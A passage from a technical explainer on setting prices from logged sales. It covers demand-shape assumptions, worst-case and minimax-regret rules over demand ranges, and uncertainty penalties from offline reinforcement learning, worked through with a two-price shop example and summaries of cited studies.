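To limit simulated revenue below the price cap, the firm has to assume something about how fast demand falls. It could assume a price at which demand reaches zero, estimated from outside evidence as described earlier. If the shop knows that nobody buys at 16, a monotone curve can predict at most 52 units just below that price, or revenue of 832. This is about half of 1,560, but the policy would still charge almost 16 and sell almost nothing. This assumption helps more when the firm also assumes that demand declines gradually. If demand falls in a straight line from 52 units at a price of 10 to zero at 16, revenue is highest at 10.

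Another option is a minimum elasticity at high prices. *Robust Welfare under Imperfect Competition* (2025) uses restrictions of this kind, which confine the elasticity to a range without assuming a formula for demand. If elasticity is at least ε at all prices above p₀, then

D(p) ≤ D(p₀) × (p/p₀)^(−ε) and R(p) ≤ R(p₀) × (p/p₀)^(1−ε).

For the shop, which sells 52 units at a price of 10, a minimum elasticity of 0.5 still allows revenue of 901 at a price of 30, so the policy could still raise the price to the cap. With a minimum of 1.5, revenue falls as the price rises above 10. But setting the minimum above 1 means assuming that any price increase reduces revenue, so the firm needs evidence for it, such as sales of similar products at higher prices.

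A third kind of restriction gives revenue a single peak. Let h(p) = −D′(p)/D(p), the share of remaining buyers lost per unit of price increase, which statisticians call the failure rate. If h(p) never falls as the price rises, the logarithm of demand is concave. Elasticity equals p × h(p), so it rises with price and passes 1, where revenue peaks, at most once.

In the original two-price example, with sales of 60 and 54, this condition rules out both curves that led to a price of 30, because the failure rate drops to zero under the flat continuation and declines gradually under constant elasticity. The highest curve still allowed is the exponential one, so simulated revenue can be at most 639, at a price of 19. A weaker condition, that elasticity never falls, also gives revenue a single peak. But it allows constant elasticity, under which revenue is still rising at the price cap, where it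 reaches 964.

The condition does not help the shop with busy and slack weeks. Its fitted curve is already flat between 8 and 10, so the failure rate there is zero and may stay at zero. For the condition to help, the shop would also need to know the size of its market. If 100 customers would take the product for free, the curve has to fall from 100 and cannot level off. The closest fit to the log is then 56.0 units at 8 and 48.4 at 10. The last row shows the results for the highest continuation of this curve.

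| Curve for busy and slack weeks | Price chosen | Predicted revenue | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained line | 30 | 2,820 | 0 |
| Monotone, continued flat | 30 | 1,560 | 0 |
| Monotone, flat until demand ends at 16 | just below 16 | 832 | almost 0 |
| Straight line from 10 to zero at 16 | 10 | 520 | 490 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 above 10 | 10 | 520 | 490 |
| Failure rate never falls, market of 100 | 13.8 | 508 | 204 |

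Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data*, tested the failure-rate condition in simulated markets where every customer would pay at least 20 and none more than 50. The firm had offered the product to 50 customers at a price of 25, 100 at 30 and 50 at 35. Over 150 runs with each of four true demand curves, prices based on their method earned close to the best possible revenue. Prices based on a fit that was only monotone sometimes led to large losses. That fit was a step function, so predicted revenue rose along each flat step and peaked at its edge, often far from any data.

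These conditions were favourable because the firm knew both ends of the demand curve, the true curves satisfied the condition, and the logged prices did not depend on demand. Chan and colleagues also prove that if the predicted share of buyers is wrong by at most 5 percentage points at every price between 20 and 50, the firm earns at least 75% of the best revenue. But their upper limit on that error is always at least the share of customers who would still buy at the highest logged price, and logging more sales at the same prices does not reduce that share.

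Shape conditions can be useful even with a single logged price. Allouah, Bahamou and Besbes (2021), in *Optimal Pricing with a Single Point*, assume the firm knows what fraction of customers bought at that price. If half did and the failure rate never falls, a well-chosen price guarantees 85% of the best possible revenue. If only 1% did, the guarantee is 48%. They also study a weaker condition, equivalent to revenue being concave in the quantity sold, under which the guarantees fall to 50% and 18%. Zou (2025), in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, derives this weaker condition from log-concave demand. Monotonicity alone gives no revenue guarantee, since everyone who bought at the old price might have been willing to pay any amount.

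The single-peak conditions can fail in ordinary markets. Chan and colleagues show that a mixture of two groups can violate the failure-rate condition even if each group satisfies it. Suppose 100 tourists will each pay up to 100 for a flight and 30 business travellers will each pay up to 500. Revenue is 13,000 at a price of 100, drops to about 3,000 just above it, and climbs to 15,000 at 500. Forcing a single peak on this revenue curve would distort the forecast, so the airline should model the two groups separately if it can tell them apart.

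### When demand really rises with price

A higher price sometimes increases sales because buyers take it as a sign of quality. Kinjo and Ebina (2026), in *Profit-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Product Improvement*, acknowledge this exception but still use a monotone network to model sales of Japanese manga. They argue that readers judge manga by reputation, reviews and where it was serialised, and that its prices vary little. For a product like perfume, the same constraint could make the model miss a real rise in demand at higher prices, leading the firm to price too low. The sales log alone may not show whether such a rise is real. If 50 units sold at a price of 8 and 54 at 10, the difference could come from busy weeks or from buyers who distrust a cheap product.

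Stockpiling can also make sales rise with price for a while. *Frequentist Shrinkage under Inequality Constraints* (2020) gives the example of households that see gasoline prices rising, expect further increases and fill their tanks now. More often, shoppers stock up during a discount and buy less afterwards. In *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior*, Hendel and Nevo (2005) estimate from two years of household purchases that models which ignore stockpiling overstate products' own-price elasticities by 30%. If the true elasticity is 0.8, such a model would report 1.04 and predict that a lasting price cut raises revenue, when the cut would lower it. The model's demand curve already falls as price rises, so a monotonicity constraint would not correct the error.

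Customers may also compare today's price with a reference price, the one they have come to expect. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024) models demand at price p and reference price r as

D(p, r) = b − ap + η⁺ × max(r − p, 0) − η⁻ × max(p − r, 0),

where η⁺ measures the response to a price below the reference and η⁻ the response to one above it. Both terms vanish once customers have grown used to the new price, so the long-run response is smaller than the immediate one.

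Suppose the shop's long-run demand between 8 and 10 is 84 − 3p, as in the original example, and η⁺ and η⁻ are both 4. After a cut from 10 to 8, the shop sells 68 units at first and 60 once customers expect the new price. After a rise from 8 to 10, it sells 46 at first and 54 later. A simulator fitted only to the first week after each change predicts revenue of 544 at a price of 8 and 460 at 10, so the policy charges 8. In the long run, the shop earns 480 at 8 but would have earned 540 at 10.

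Under this formula, demand always falls with price when the reference price is fixed, but it can appear to rise with price in a log that omits the reference price. With the same numbers, a price of 9 sells 69 units when customers expect 12, while a price of 8 sells only 56 when they expect 7. A monotone fit on price alone would pool these two observations. Even if the simulator's state includes recent prices, the firm should constrain only the effect of today's price, because a higher price last week can increase sales today.

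## Choosing among prices whose demand is known only within a range

Even assuming monotonicity, many demand curves fit the log equally well, and a simulator that predicts a single sales figure at each price uses only one of them. A firm can instead keep them all and calculate the lowest and highest sales they allow at each price. Economists call this partial identification because the data and assumptions determine only a range for a quantity, and more data of the same kind do not shrink that range to a point. The firm then needs a rule for choosing a price based on these ranges, and some rules prevent model exploitation while others can reintroduce it.

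### From charged prices to ranges

If demand never rises with price, sales at an untried price are at most those at the nearest lower price in the log and at least those at the nearest higher one. The two-price shop would therefore sell between 54 and 60 units at a price of 9. The log contains no price above 10, so the only lower limit on sales above that price is zero.

| Price | Units sold | Revenue |
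|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 480 |
| 9 | 54 to 60 | 486 to 540 |
| 10 | 54 | 540 |
| 12 | 0 to 54 | 0 to 648 |
| 14 | 0 to 54 | 0 to 756 |
| 30 | 0 to 54 | 0 to 1,620 |

These ranges are right only if average sales in the log reflect demand at each price. In the earlier log, in which the manager charged 10 mainly on busy days, sales at 9 would have to be at least 66 units (the average at 10) and at most 48 (the average at 8). An empty range like this is a warning that the manager charged more when demand was high, or that demand rises with price.

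### The worst-case rule and the regret rule

The worst-case rule picks the price with the highest guaranteed revenue. For the shop, that price is 10, which guarantees 540, while guaranteed revenue at every higher price is zero. The choice happens to be correct, but the rule would also have picked 10 if demand had stayed at 54 units up to a price of 12, and the shop would then have earned 108 less per period than it could have.

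If the firm assumes only that demand never rises with price, the worst-case rule never picks a price the firm hasn't already charged. At any price between two it has charged, the firm is guaranteed only the sales it made at the higher one, so the higher one guarantees more revenue. Bian and colleagues recall the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 objection that the worst-case rule is "ultrapessimistic", and propose minimax regret instead. For each price, the firm finds the demand curve under which that price's revenue falls furthest short of the best available price's. It then picks the price whose largest shortfall is smallest.

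Suppose the shop may charge 8, 10 or 12. If it charges 10, the worst case is that 12 would have sold 54 units, a regret of 648 − 540 = 108. If it charges 12, the worst case is that nobody buys, a regret of 540. The rule therefore picks 10. If the list has 30 instead of 12, the maximum regret from charging 10 rises to 1,620 − 540 = 1,080, while the maximum from charging 30 is still 540, so the rule picks 30. Nobody actually buys at 30, and the shop loses as much as it did with the worst simulators in the earlier sections. When the list has only one price above 10, the rule picks that price once it exceeds 20.

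Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because its choice can depend on which other options are on the list. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the rule's choice if someone adds a suitable new option. Ranking options by their worst case avoids this problem, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out, because adding or removing options doesn't change the order of the others. Charles Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that minimax regret still never chooses a dominated option, one that another option matches or beats in every possible case. That holds for the shop, since 30 would be the best price if demand stayed at 54. But it is of little help to a firm that drew up its price list without much thought, because the rule's choice can still depend on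 that list.

The result also depends on how the firm calculates regret. Bian and colleagues compare the highest possible value of one price with the lowest possible value of another, using a separate range for each. Higbee (2022), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, argues that both values must come from the same demand curve. If 30 sells 54 units, for example, 29 cannot sell none. For the shop, the two calculations lead to these choices:

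| Prices the shop may charge | Choice with separate ranges | Choice with one demand curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 8, 10, 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 8, 10, 29, 30 | 10 | 29 |
| Every whole price from 8 to 30 | 10 | 15 or 16 |

When each price has its own demand range, adding 29 to the list makes the shop choose 10 again, but only because the calculation allows for selling 54 units at 29 and none at 30, and also for the reverse. With a single demand curve and the full list of prices, the rule chooses a compromise price between 10 and 30. The shop would earn 135 at a price of 15 and nothing at 16.

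Other criteria are less sensitive to the list of available prices. Allouah and colleagues rank prices by the share of the best possible revenue they guarantee. With 30 on the list, a price of 10 guarantees a third (540 out of 1,620) and any higher price guarantees nothing, so the shop would still charge 10. The shop could also randomise. With 8, 10 and 30 available, charging 30 two-thirds of the time and 10 otherwise cuts the largest average regret from 540 to 360. In the true market, the shop would lose the full 360 on average.

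Minimax regret is more convincing when the new prices lie between tested ones. Higbee applied it to an experiment in rural Kenya that offered households a connection to the electricity grid for 0, 15, 25 or 35 thousand shillings. The planner could choose any multiple of 2.5 up to 35, and in effect sought to maximize price times the share of households that buy. Of the tested prices, 15 did best, and the worst-case rule would charge it to everyone. The regret rule chose 10 when all households had to be charged the same price. When the price could vary with household size and income, it gave more than 97% of households a price that the experiment had not tested. Every available price was either tested or between two tested prices, so no demand range was as wide as the shop's at a price of 30. Higbee calculated what could happen at the new prices, but the study did not test them on households.

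### Narrower ranges from stronger assumptions

The shop's problem at a price of 30 comes from an implausible upper limit of 54 units on demand. The failure-rate condition from the previous section lowers that limit to about 19 units and caps revenue at prices above 10 at 639. Charging 10 therefore has a regret of at most 99, while any higher price could still have a regret of 540. The regret rule now picks 10, whatever other prices are on the list.

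Marla, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids*, work out how much this condition helps in auctions. A reserve is the lowest price at which the seller will sell. People who value the item below the reserve do not bid, so the log lacks data below the lowest past price instead of above the highest. The paper shows two sets of bidders who produce identical records at a reserve of 1, although the best reserve is 2/3 for one set and 1/2 for the other. Running more auctions at the old reserves cannot reduce the worst-case regret below a certain level.

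Under the failure-rate condition, the log is sometimes enough to determine the best reserve. When it isn't, the reserve with the smallest worst-case regret is always below the lowest reserve already used. Marla and colleagues tested their rule against a standard fitted Weibull curve on eBay auctions of Palm Pilots, using bids held back from the fitting. Their rule had lower regret at four to seven of the eight most common opening bids, depending on how many silent bidders they assumed. Reusing the old opening bid lost up to 54% of the best revenue.

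Knowing how past prices were chosen can also narrow the range. *Learning from Historical Transactions* (2026) considers a supplier who sells through a retailer and knows which retail price the retailer set at each wholesale price. If the retailer always chose the most profitable price, the supplier can rule out every demand curve under which a different price would have earned the retailer more.

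Even the worst-case rule is unsafe if it relies on a false assumption. Higbee assumes that demand is convex, meaning that each further price increase of the same size loses no more buyers than the one before. Under this assumption, the shop would sell at least as much as the straight line through its two observations predicts, so the worst-case rule would charge 14, the same price as a policy trained on that line. But the shop's true demand becomes steeper above 10, so it is not convex.

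### Ranges when stock carries over

Bian and colleagues extend both rules to a seller with a fixed stock to sell over several periods. They assume that demand depends only on the period and the price, and that raising the price never makes low demand less likely. Their method takes the following steps.

1. For each period and each charged price, estimate F(d), the probability that demand is at most d, from the share of records in which it was.
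2. Widen each estimate by a margin proportional to √(log N / n), where N is the number of recorded selling seasons and n the number of records at that price in that period.
3. For an uncharged price, take the lower limit on F(d) from the cheaper prices and the upper limit from the dearer ones, using whichever price gives the tightest limit.
4. Start with the last period. For every stock level, calculate the range of values for each price, and choose a price with the worst-case rule or the regret rule.
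5. Carry the low estimate of the chosen price's value back to the period before, and repeat.

For a stock of x units and a price a, the value in step 4 is

Q(x, a; F) = a × x + Σ [ V(x − d) − V(x − d − 1) − a ] × F(d), summed over d from 0 to x − 1,

where V is the estimated value of the stock left for the next period. The bracket compares what one more unit would be worth tomorrow with the price it would fetch today. If the unit is worth less tomorrow, low demand today is the worst case. If it is worth more, high demand is. In the earlier airline example, the last seat was worth 120 tomorrow, so at a price of 100 the worst that could happen today was a sale.

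Bian and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst-case policy's regret is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the estimation error at charged prices, which shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N). The second applies only where the best price is missing from the log, and equals the gap in expected sales between the neighbouring charged prices, plus a margin for noise. This term does not shrink with more data. For the two-price shop, the gap would be 6 units if the best price were 9 and 54 units if it were above 10. Bian and colleagues also show that a demand curve consistent with the log can produce a regret this large.

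Bian and colleagues state the same bound for the regret rule, but the two-price example contradicts it. The shop's best price, 10, is in the log, so the bound implies that regret falls to zero as data accumulate. Yet when the list is 8, 10 and 30, the rule sets the price at 30 and the shop loses 540 per period, however long the log is. They also describe a case in which the regret rule selects a price that was never charged, even though one that was charged is best. Their proof for the worst-case policy relies on that policy choosing the price with the highest low estimate, which the regret rule need not do.

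They also show that the worst-case policy never picks a price that was never charged if the upper limit on F(d) at that price comes from a higher price that was charged. The policy can pick a new price only above all the charged ones, and in a one-period problem, whether it does so depends on a constant that the analyst sets.

### The constant above the highest charged price

When the log contains no higher price, Bian and colleagues cap F(d) at 1 − ε, with ε set to 0.02 in their experiments. For every quantity up to the full stock, the method therefore assumes at least a 2% chance that customers want that much or more, however high the price. This makes expected sales at least 2% of the stock.

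With 15 units in stock, as in their simulations, this is only 0.3 units. But if the two-price shop holds 1,500 units, the method assumes that it will sell at least 30 on average at a price of 30, for a guaranteed revenue of 900. The same constant also raises the guarantee at a price of 10, but only to about 829, so with this larger stock even the cautious worst-case rule charges 30 and exploits the model. Nothing in the log justifies a value of ε above zero, so a firm should use one only if it has outside evidence that some customers would still buy.

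### Simulated markets

Bian and colleagues tested both rules on logs of 50 simulated selling seasons, each with 15 units to sell over 10, 15 or 20 periods at prices from 1 to 10. Three of the four old pricing policies never charged certain prices: 1, 5 and 10 in one log; 2, 4 and 8 in another; and 3, 6, 7 and 9 in a third. The fourth always charged about half the best price. They compared the rules with three general methods for learning from logs, which penalise or avoid actions with little data.

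The regret rule earned the most in most settings, and its lead was clearest where the old prices were half the best ones. In a few settings it came close to a policy given the true demand. It chose missing prices in almost every setting. The worst-case rule did so only when the missing prices included 10, the highest on the list, and the three general methods never did.

These markets suit a rule that favours high prices. In one of the two demand models, a seller charging 10 still sells 0.75 units per period on average, enough to sell the entire stock of 15 units over 20 periods. Pricing too high in these markets loses some sales, whereas in the two-price shop it loses all of them.

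Two further tests, each over ten periods, violated the monotonicity assumption. In one, demand rose between prices of 5 and 7 and fell elsewhere, and the regret rule still did best under all four old policies. In the other, demand fell up to a price of 8 and was slightly higher at 9 and 10. In that test, the regret rule did best under only one of the four old policies, and other methods outperformed it when the old prices had been half the best ones. The worst-case rule performed well in both tests.

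Bian and colleagues suggest that the second test was harder because the best price lay where demand was not monotone. But the regret rule may have done poorly simply because high prices sold badly, as they do in the two-price shop. By the paper's formulas, a price of 10 sells 1.9 units per period in the first test, enough to clear the stock in ten periods. In the second test it sells 0.18 per period, fewer than two units over the ten periods, while a price of 6 would sell nearly everything.

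### Airline tickets

The same researchers applied the methods to Expedia data on 179 non-stop flights from New York to Charlotte, each observed on ten search dates. They grouped fares into ten levels from 149 to 1,272 dollars and treated the 757-dollar level, which appeared only twice, as missing. The regret rule earned the most, followed by one of the general methods and then the worst-case rule.

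The revenues come from 500 simulated runs of a demand model that Bian and colleagues fitted to the same logged data, not from ticket sales at these prices. An error in that data can therefore both distort the policy's prices and inflate its simulated revenue.

The risk is serious here because the regret rule chose the highest fare, 1,272, in 85 of the 90 reported combinations of date and remaining seats, and that fare is one of the rarest in the log. It has only 16 records, with average demand of 0.25, or four tickets in total. Average revenue per record is 318 dollars at 1,272, compared with 214 at 383, a fare with 305 records. If two of the four tickets had gone unsold, the average at 1,272 would have been 159, and 383 would have looked better. This is the selection among noisy estimates described earlier. The regret rule chose 757, the only fare that tested the method's use of ranges,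 in just two of the 90 combinations.

### Limits on how fast demand can change

Monotonicity puts no floor under demand above the highest charged price, but a limit on how fast demand can change does. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, apply such a limit to differences between people. They assume that the average response to an action changes by at most L per unit of distance between two people's characteristics. If the log never shows the action for people like x, the response there is at least

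the largest value of [ μ(x′) − L × distance(x, x′) ] over all people x′ for whom it does,

where μ is the response estimated from the log. The upper limit is the smallest value of the same expression with a plus sign.

Suppose a shop has offered a price of 30 only to people who have been customers for at least 12 months, and 40% of those at exactly 12 months bought. If the probability of buying changes by at most 2 percentage points per month, someone who has been a customer for two months would buy at that price with a probability between 20% and 60%.

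Khan and colleagues tested the method on data from Yahoo's front page, where the action was the article shown and the response was whether the user clicked. The data came from a policy that showed some users only promising articles, and the researchers used it to evaluate policies that restricted fewer users. A fitted model's predictions were too high, as happens in model exploitation. With L set to 1, the method's ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than ranges calculated by assuming only that a click rate lies between 0 and 1. With larger values of L, the method's ranges consistently overlapped with the results of showing articles at random.

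This version needs at least some customers who were quoted the price. The two-price shop has none above 10, so it must instead assume a limit on how fast demand changes with price. Bian and colleagues outline a similar limit on how fast a price's total value can change. If the shop's sales fall by at most L units for each unit increase in price, it sells at least 54 − L × (p − 10) units at a price p above 10. With L = 9, the minimum at a price of 14 is 18 units, which is the true figure, and the worst-case rule still chooses 10. With L = 3, the minimum is 42 units, and the rule chooses 14, where the shop earns 252 instead of the calculated minimum of 588. The rule chooses a price above 10 whenever L is below 5.4.

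In the log, sales fell by 3 units per unit of price between prices of 8 and 10, so L must be at least 3, but any larger value fits equally well. Khan and colleagues warn that the steepest change in the data gives only a lower limit, because the response may change much faster where there are no data. More data can raise that limit, as their test on a set of yeast measurements shows. With 1,000 records, the data were inconsistent with L = 1 in about a fifth of the trials, and with 10,000 records, in all of them. The data were never inconsistent with L = 3, but L = 3 could still be too low for cases outside the data.

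Khan and colleagues recommend working out which values of L would justify a decision and then judging whether those values are plausible, rather than committing to one value. For the shop, a price of 12 is certain to earn at least as much as 10 only if L is at most 4.5, and a price of 14 only if L is at most about 3.9. Before moving to 12, the shop would need evidence from outside its log that demand does not become more than 50% steeper above 10.

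## Penalising the policy where the simulator is uncertain

Calculating a range of possible sales for every price becomes hard when the simulator has dozens of inputs. An easier method from reinforcement learning is to estimate how uncertain the simulator's predictions are for each price in each situation, and to deduct a penalty for that uncertainty from simulated revenue during training. This is a form of pessimism, which means choosing actions by a low estimate of their value, so that actions with uncertain outcomes are valued less. The penalty should reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and not the randomness of demand, because daily sales at a price can be erratic even when their average is well known.

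Pessimism works well when data are sparse. In an earlier example, noise led the shop to choose a rarely charged price worth 500 over nine well-known ones worth 540 about 17% of the time. If the shop subtracts one standard error from every estimate, that share falls to about 3%. But if the rarely charged price truly earned 580, the same subtraction would cut the shop's chance of choosing it from 74% to 40%.

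A price missing from the log is a harder case because no standard error covers the possible mistake. The firm needs another measure of how wrong the simulator might be.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, leave the training loop as it is and change only the reward, which becomes

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ × u(s, a).

Here r̂ is the simulated revenue from price a in situation s, u estimates the simulator's error for that price and situation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

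1. Let V(s) be what the policy would really earn from situation s onwards. Let G be the average of V over the next situations that the simulator predicts, minus its average over those that really follow. Adding up γG over a simulated run, with the usual discounting, gives exactly the amount by which the simulator overstates the policy's revenue.
2. Nobody can calculate G, because V is unknown. But if one period's reward never exceeds r_max in size, V never exceeds r_max/(1 − γ). G is then at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the transition error, which again adds up the absolute differences between true and simulated probabilities.
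3. Suppose u(s, a) is at least as large as the transition error for every situation and price, and λ = γ × r_max/(1 − γ). Then, for every policy π,

J_market(π) ≥ E_simulator[ Σₜ γᵗ × ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ × u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

The right side is what the policy earns on the penalised reward, so training raises a lower bound on its market revenue. Yu and colleagues also prove that the trained policy earns at least what any other policy π earns, minus 2λ times the simulator's total uncertainty when it runs π. That total is small for the old pricing rule, because the simulator learned from that rule's records, so the new policy should earn at least about as much as the old one.

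All of this depends on the condition in step 3, which must hold even for prices the firm never charged. If the simulator also learns the reward, u must cover errors in the reward too. In the two-price shop, all of the error is in the reward, so the penalty at each price must be at least as large as the overestimate of revenue. For the straight line, the penalty at a price of 14 must be at least 336.

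The theoretical λ is also too large to use over long horizons, for the same reason that the simulation lemma's bounds are so loose. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99 times the largest possible reward, r_max. A simulator that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states has a transition error of 0.02, so the penalty is about twice r_max and every price appears to lose money. In practice, people choose λ by hand.

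The practical version of u has no guarantee either. Yu and colleagues train an ensemble, several neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the outcome, and u is the largest predicted standard deviation. A predicted standard deviation mainly reflects how random the logged outcomes were, so a hotel using this u would penalise a well-tested price whose bookings vary from day to day. Many later methods instead use disagreement, the spread of the networks' mean predictions.

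### Ending episodes that leave known territory

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides all combinations of situation and action into known and unknown. In the experiments, a combination is unknown if the predictions of any two of four networks differ by more than a set threshold. When the policy chooses an unknown combination, the simulated episode moves to a halt state, and the policy receives a negative reward in every remaining period.

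If the simulator really is accurate wherever the method labels it known, it can overstate a policy's revenue only through small errors in the known region and in the starting situations. Those errors shrink as the log grows. The regret has another part that does not shrink, at most

2 × r_max/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ],

where T is the number of periods before the best policy first chooses an unknown combination. At γ = 0.95, the last factor is 1 if that happens immediately and 0.05 if it happens after 60 periods. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from the log can avoid a loss of roughly this size in the worst case. If the two-price shop's best price had been 12, the bound would apply in full from the first day.

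A deduction is less strict than a halt. It lets a hotel charge an untested price on one peak night, if the simulated gain exceeds the penalty, and then return to familiar prices. Under a halt, the hotel would lose more from that night than it could earn over the rest of the season.

The 2020 scores on D4RL, a benchmark of logged data from simulated robots, are now of historical interest. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Kidambi and colleagues reported an average over twelve datasets of 64.4 for their method and 36.6 for the penalty method of Yu and colleagues. On one dataset from a hopping robot, the penalty method scored 23.7, the same training without the penalty scored 56.0, and simple imitation of the logged actions scored 111.9. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reports averages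 of 70.3 for the penalty method and 83.6 for VIPO (2025), the best method with built-in pessimism in its comparison.

Later methods apply the pessimism at other points. COMBO (2021) directly lowers the estimated values of poorly supported actions, as conservative Q-learning does without a simulator. RAMBO (2022) trains the model and the policy against each other, the model to reduce the policy's revenue while still fitting the log, and the policy to earn well anyway. In the two-price shop, a fully flexible model trained this way would predict no sales above 10, which leads to the worst-case rule of the previous section. If the model had to be a straight line, only 84 − 3p would fit the log, and the policy would charge 14.

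Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that disagreement between models about the next situation can be a poor guide to overestimated value. Their method samples next situations from several models, calculates the future reward each one implies, and penalises the spread of those values. It also ends episodes that reach implausible situations. Penalising the spread of values makes sense for a hotel, because models that disagree by one room when fifty remain imply nearly the same revenue, while the same disagreement about the last room can change the implied revenue a great deal.

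### When every model is wrong in the same way

Disagreement measures how much a set of models differ from one another, so it does not detect an error they all share. The two-price shop is an extreme case. Suppose the shop fits many straight lines, each to a different random sample of its records. Because noise is negligible, every line predicts 42 units at a price of 14. The disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ, and the policy charges 14.

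With a shorter log, the copies would at least differ a little. In the earlier calculation, noise gave the prediction at 14 a standard error of about 3.6 units, so a penalty of about 7 standard deviations would cover the true error of 24 units. More data of the same kind weakens the safeguard, because with a hundred times as much, the penalty would have to be about 67 standard deviations.

Frauenknecht and colleagues, who end simulated episodes where disagreement is high, regard disagreement as a good indicator of error only if the model has enough capacity, that is, enough flexibility to represent the truth. A straight line fails that condition because it cannot bend at 10. But capacity is not sufficient. Boosted trees can represent a bend at 10, yet every tree fitted to this log predicts 54 units at all higher prices, so the copies agree again and the policy charges 30.

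Neural networks do better at flagging unfamiliar actions. In a small test by Ni and colleagues, the log contained only one of two possible actions, and an ensemble's predictions varied about ten times as much for the missing action as for the logged one. But that variation comes from the networks' random starting points and design, so its size need not match the size of the error.

The shop can deliberately create disagreement between models by giving them different extrapolation rules. At a price of 14, the straight line predicts 42 units, the exponential curve 43.7, constant elasticity 46.1 and the flat rule 54. The average is 46.5 and the standard deviation about 4.6, while true demand is 18. Predicted revenue averages 650, with a standard deviation of 64. A penalty of about 1.7 standard deviations lowers the revenue estimate at 14 to 540, which is what the shop earns at a price of 10.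 Lowering it to the true revenue of 252 takes a penalty of about 6.2 standard deviations.

A penalty that rules out a price of 14 may still leave high scores for prices between 10 and 14, because the four curves have diverged less there. In the next table, the policy can choose any whole price from 8 to 30. Each price's score is its average simulated revenue minus λ standard deviations.

| Penalty strength λ | Price chosen | Simulated revenue before penalty | True revenue |
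|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 787 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 722 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 672 | 135 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 627 | 351 |
| 2 | 11 | 572 | 495 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 540 | 540 |

The shop keeps its price at 10 once λ exceeds about 2.4. λ would have to be about 6.4 for penalised revenue to be a lower bound on true revenue at every price, so a penalty can lead to the right choice with a λ well below what the theoretical condition requires. But the shop could not tell from the log that 2.4 is enough. If demand had stayed at 54 units up to a price of 12, the same penalty would have kept the price at 10 and cost the shop 108 per period.

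Relying on the most pessimistic model is no safer here. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) ranks the models at each step by the future value they predict, keeps the lowest few, and gives each a weight proportional to exp(−q/λ), where q is the predicted value, so a smaller λ puts more weight on the lowest prediction. The proof that the result does not overstate true revenue requires the true model to be in the ensemble, but none of the shop's four curves is the true one. The straight line is the lowest curve at every price above 10, so a policy that used only the lowest prediction would charge 14.

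Adding a better-informed demand curve helps more than adjusting the formula. Suppose the shop believes, from evidence outside the log, that demand ends at a price of 20, and adds a curve that falls in a straight line from 54 units at a price of 10 to zero at 20. The λ needed to keep the price at 10 then falls from 2.4 to about 1.3. With the correct end price of 16, the required λ falls to about 0.5.

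Another remedy is to measure distance from the data instead of disagreement between models. SUMO, a 2025 method that averages 81.5 in the comparison by Ni and colleagues, estimates uncertainty by searching for the nearest logged records. This kind of measure can flag a price of 14 even when all the models agree, because the nearest logged price is 4 away. The firm still has to decide how much revenue to deduct per unit of distance. To stay at 10, the shop has to deduct at least 24 for each unit of price above 10 with the straight line, and at least 54 with the flat rule. Choosing this figure requires the same kind of judgement as choosing the limit L on how fast demand can change.

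### How strong the penalty should be

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, show what happens when the penalty weight λ is too low or too high. They trained a model with five prediction heads on records from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and used the variance of the heads' predictions as the penalty. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the learned model, but under the real dynamics the robot often collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. With λ at 1, it learned to walk. Li and colleagues also trained a walking policy on about an hour of records from the physical robot, and the policy worked on the hardware.

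These values of λ do not carry over to other problems, because they depend on how each study scales its rewards and measures uncertainty. Li and colleagues note that the penalty may need adjusting for each task.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, rebuilt this training method. At several penalty strengths, they compared the policy's reward in the learned model (the imagined reward) with its reward in a physics simulator that stands in for the real robot (the achieved reward). Without a penalty, the policy earned a higher imagined reward but entered more uncertain situations. As λ rose, the imagined reward fell and the gap between the two rewards narrowed. The shop's table has the same pattern, with a gap of 787 when λ is 0 and no gap when it is 2.5.

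A small gap shows that the learned model predicts the policy's reward well, but the policy may still be bad. A robot that stands still has low imagined and achieved rewards. Similarly, a shop that always charges 8 will earn the 480 that its simulator predicts, but this is 60 less per period than it would earn by charging 10. A firm that used the gap alone to choose λ would favour penalties that are too strong.

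Zymla and colleagues also tested a pretrained model that Li's group released. On Zymla's own records from the same type of robot, its predictions were about as bad as always guessing the average. A learned simulator that works for one log may therefore be useless for another, even when both come from nominally the same system.

The robot researchers could compare penalties by running each policy under the true dynamics. To do the same, a firm would have to charge each policy's prices. It could instead hold out its highest logged price and find the λ that would have lowered the prediction there to actual sales. In the earlier hold-out example, where the shop had also charged 6, the four rules predict an average of 56.1 units at a price of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and actual sales are 54. A penalty of 0.9 standard deviations would have covered the difference. But with a penalty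 of about that strength, the policy in the table charges 15 and earns 135, because demand bends at a higher price than any the shop could hold out.

### Failures caused by short simulated episodes

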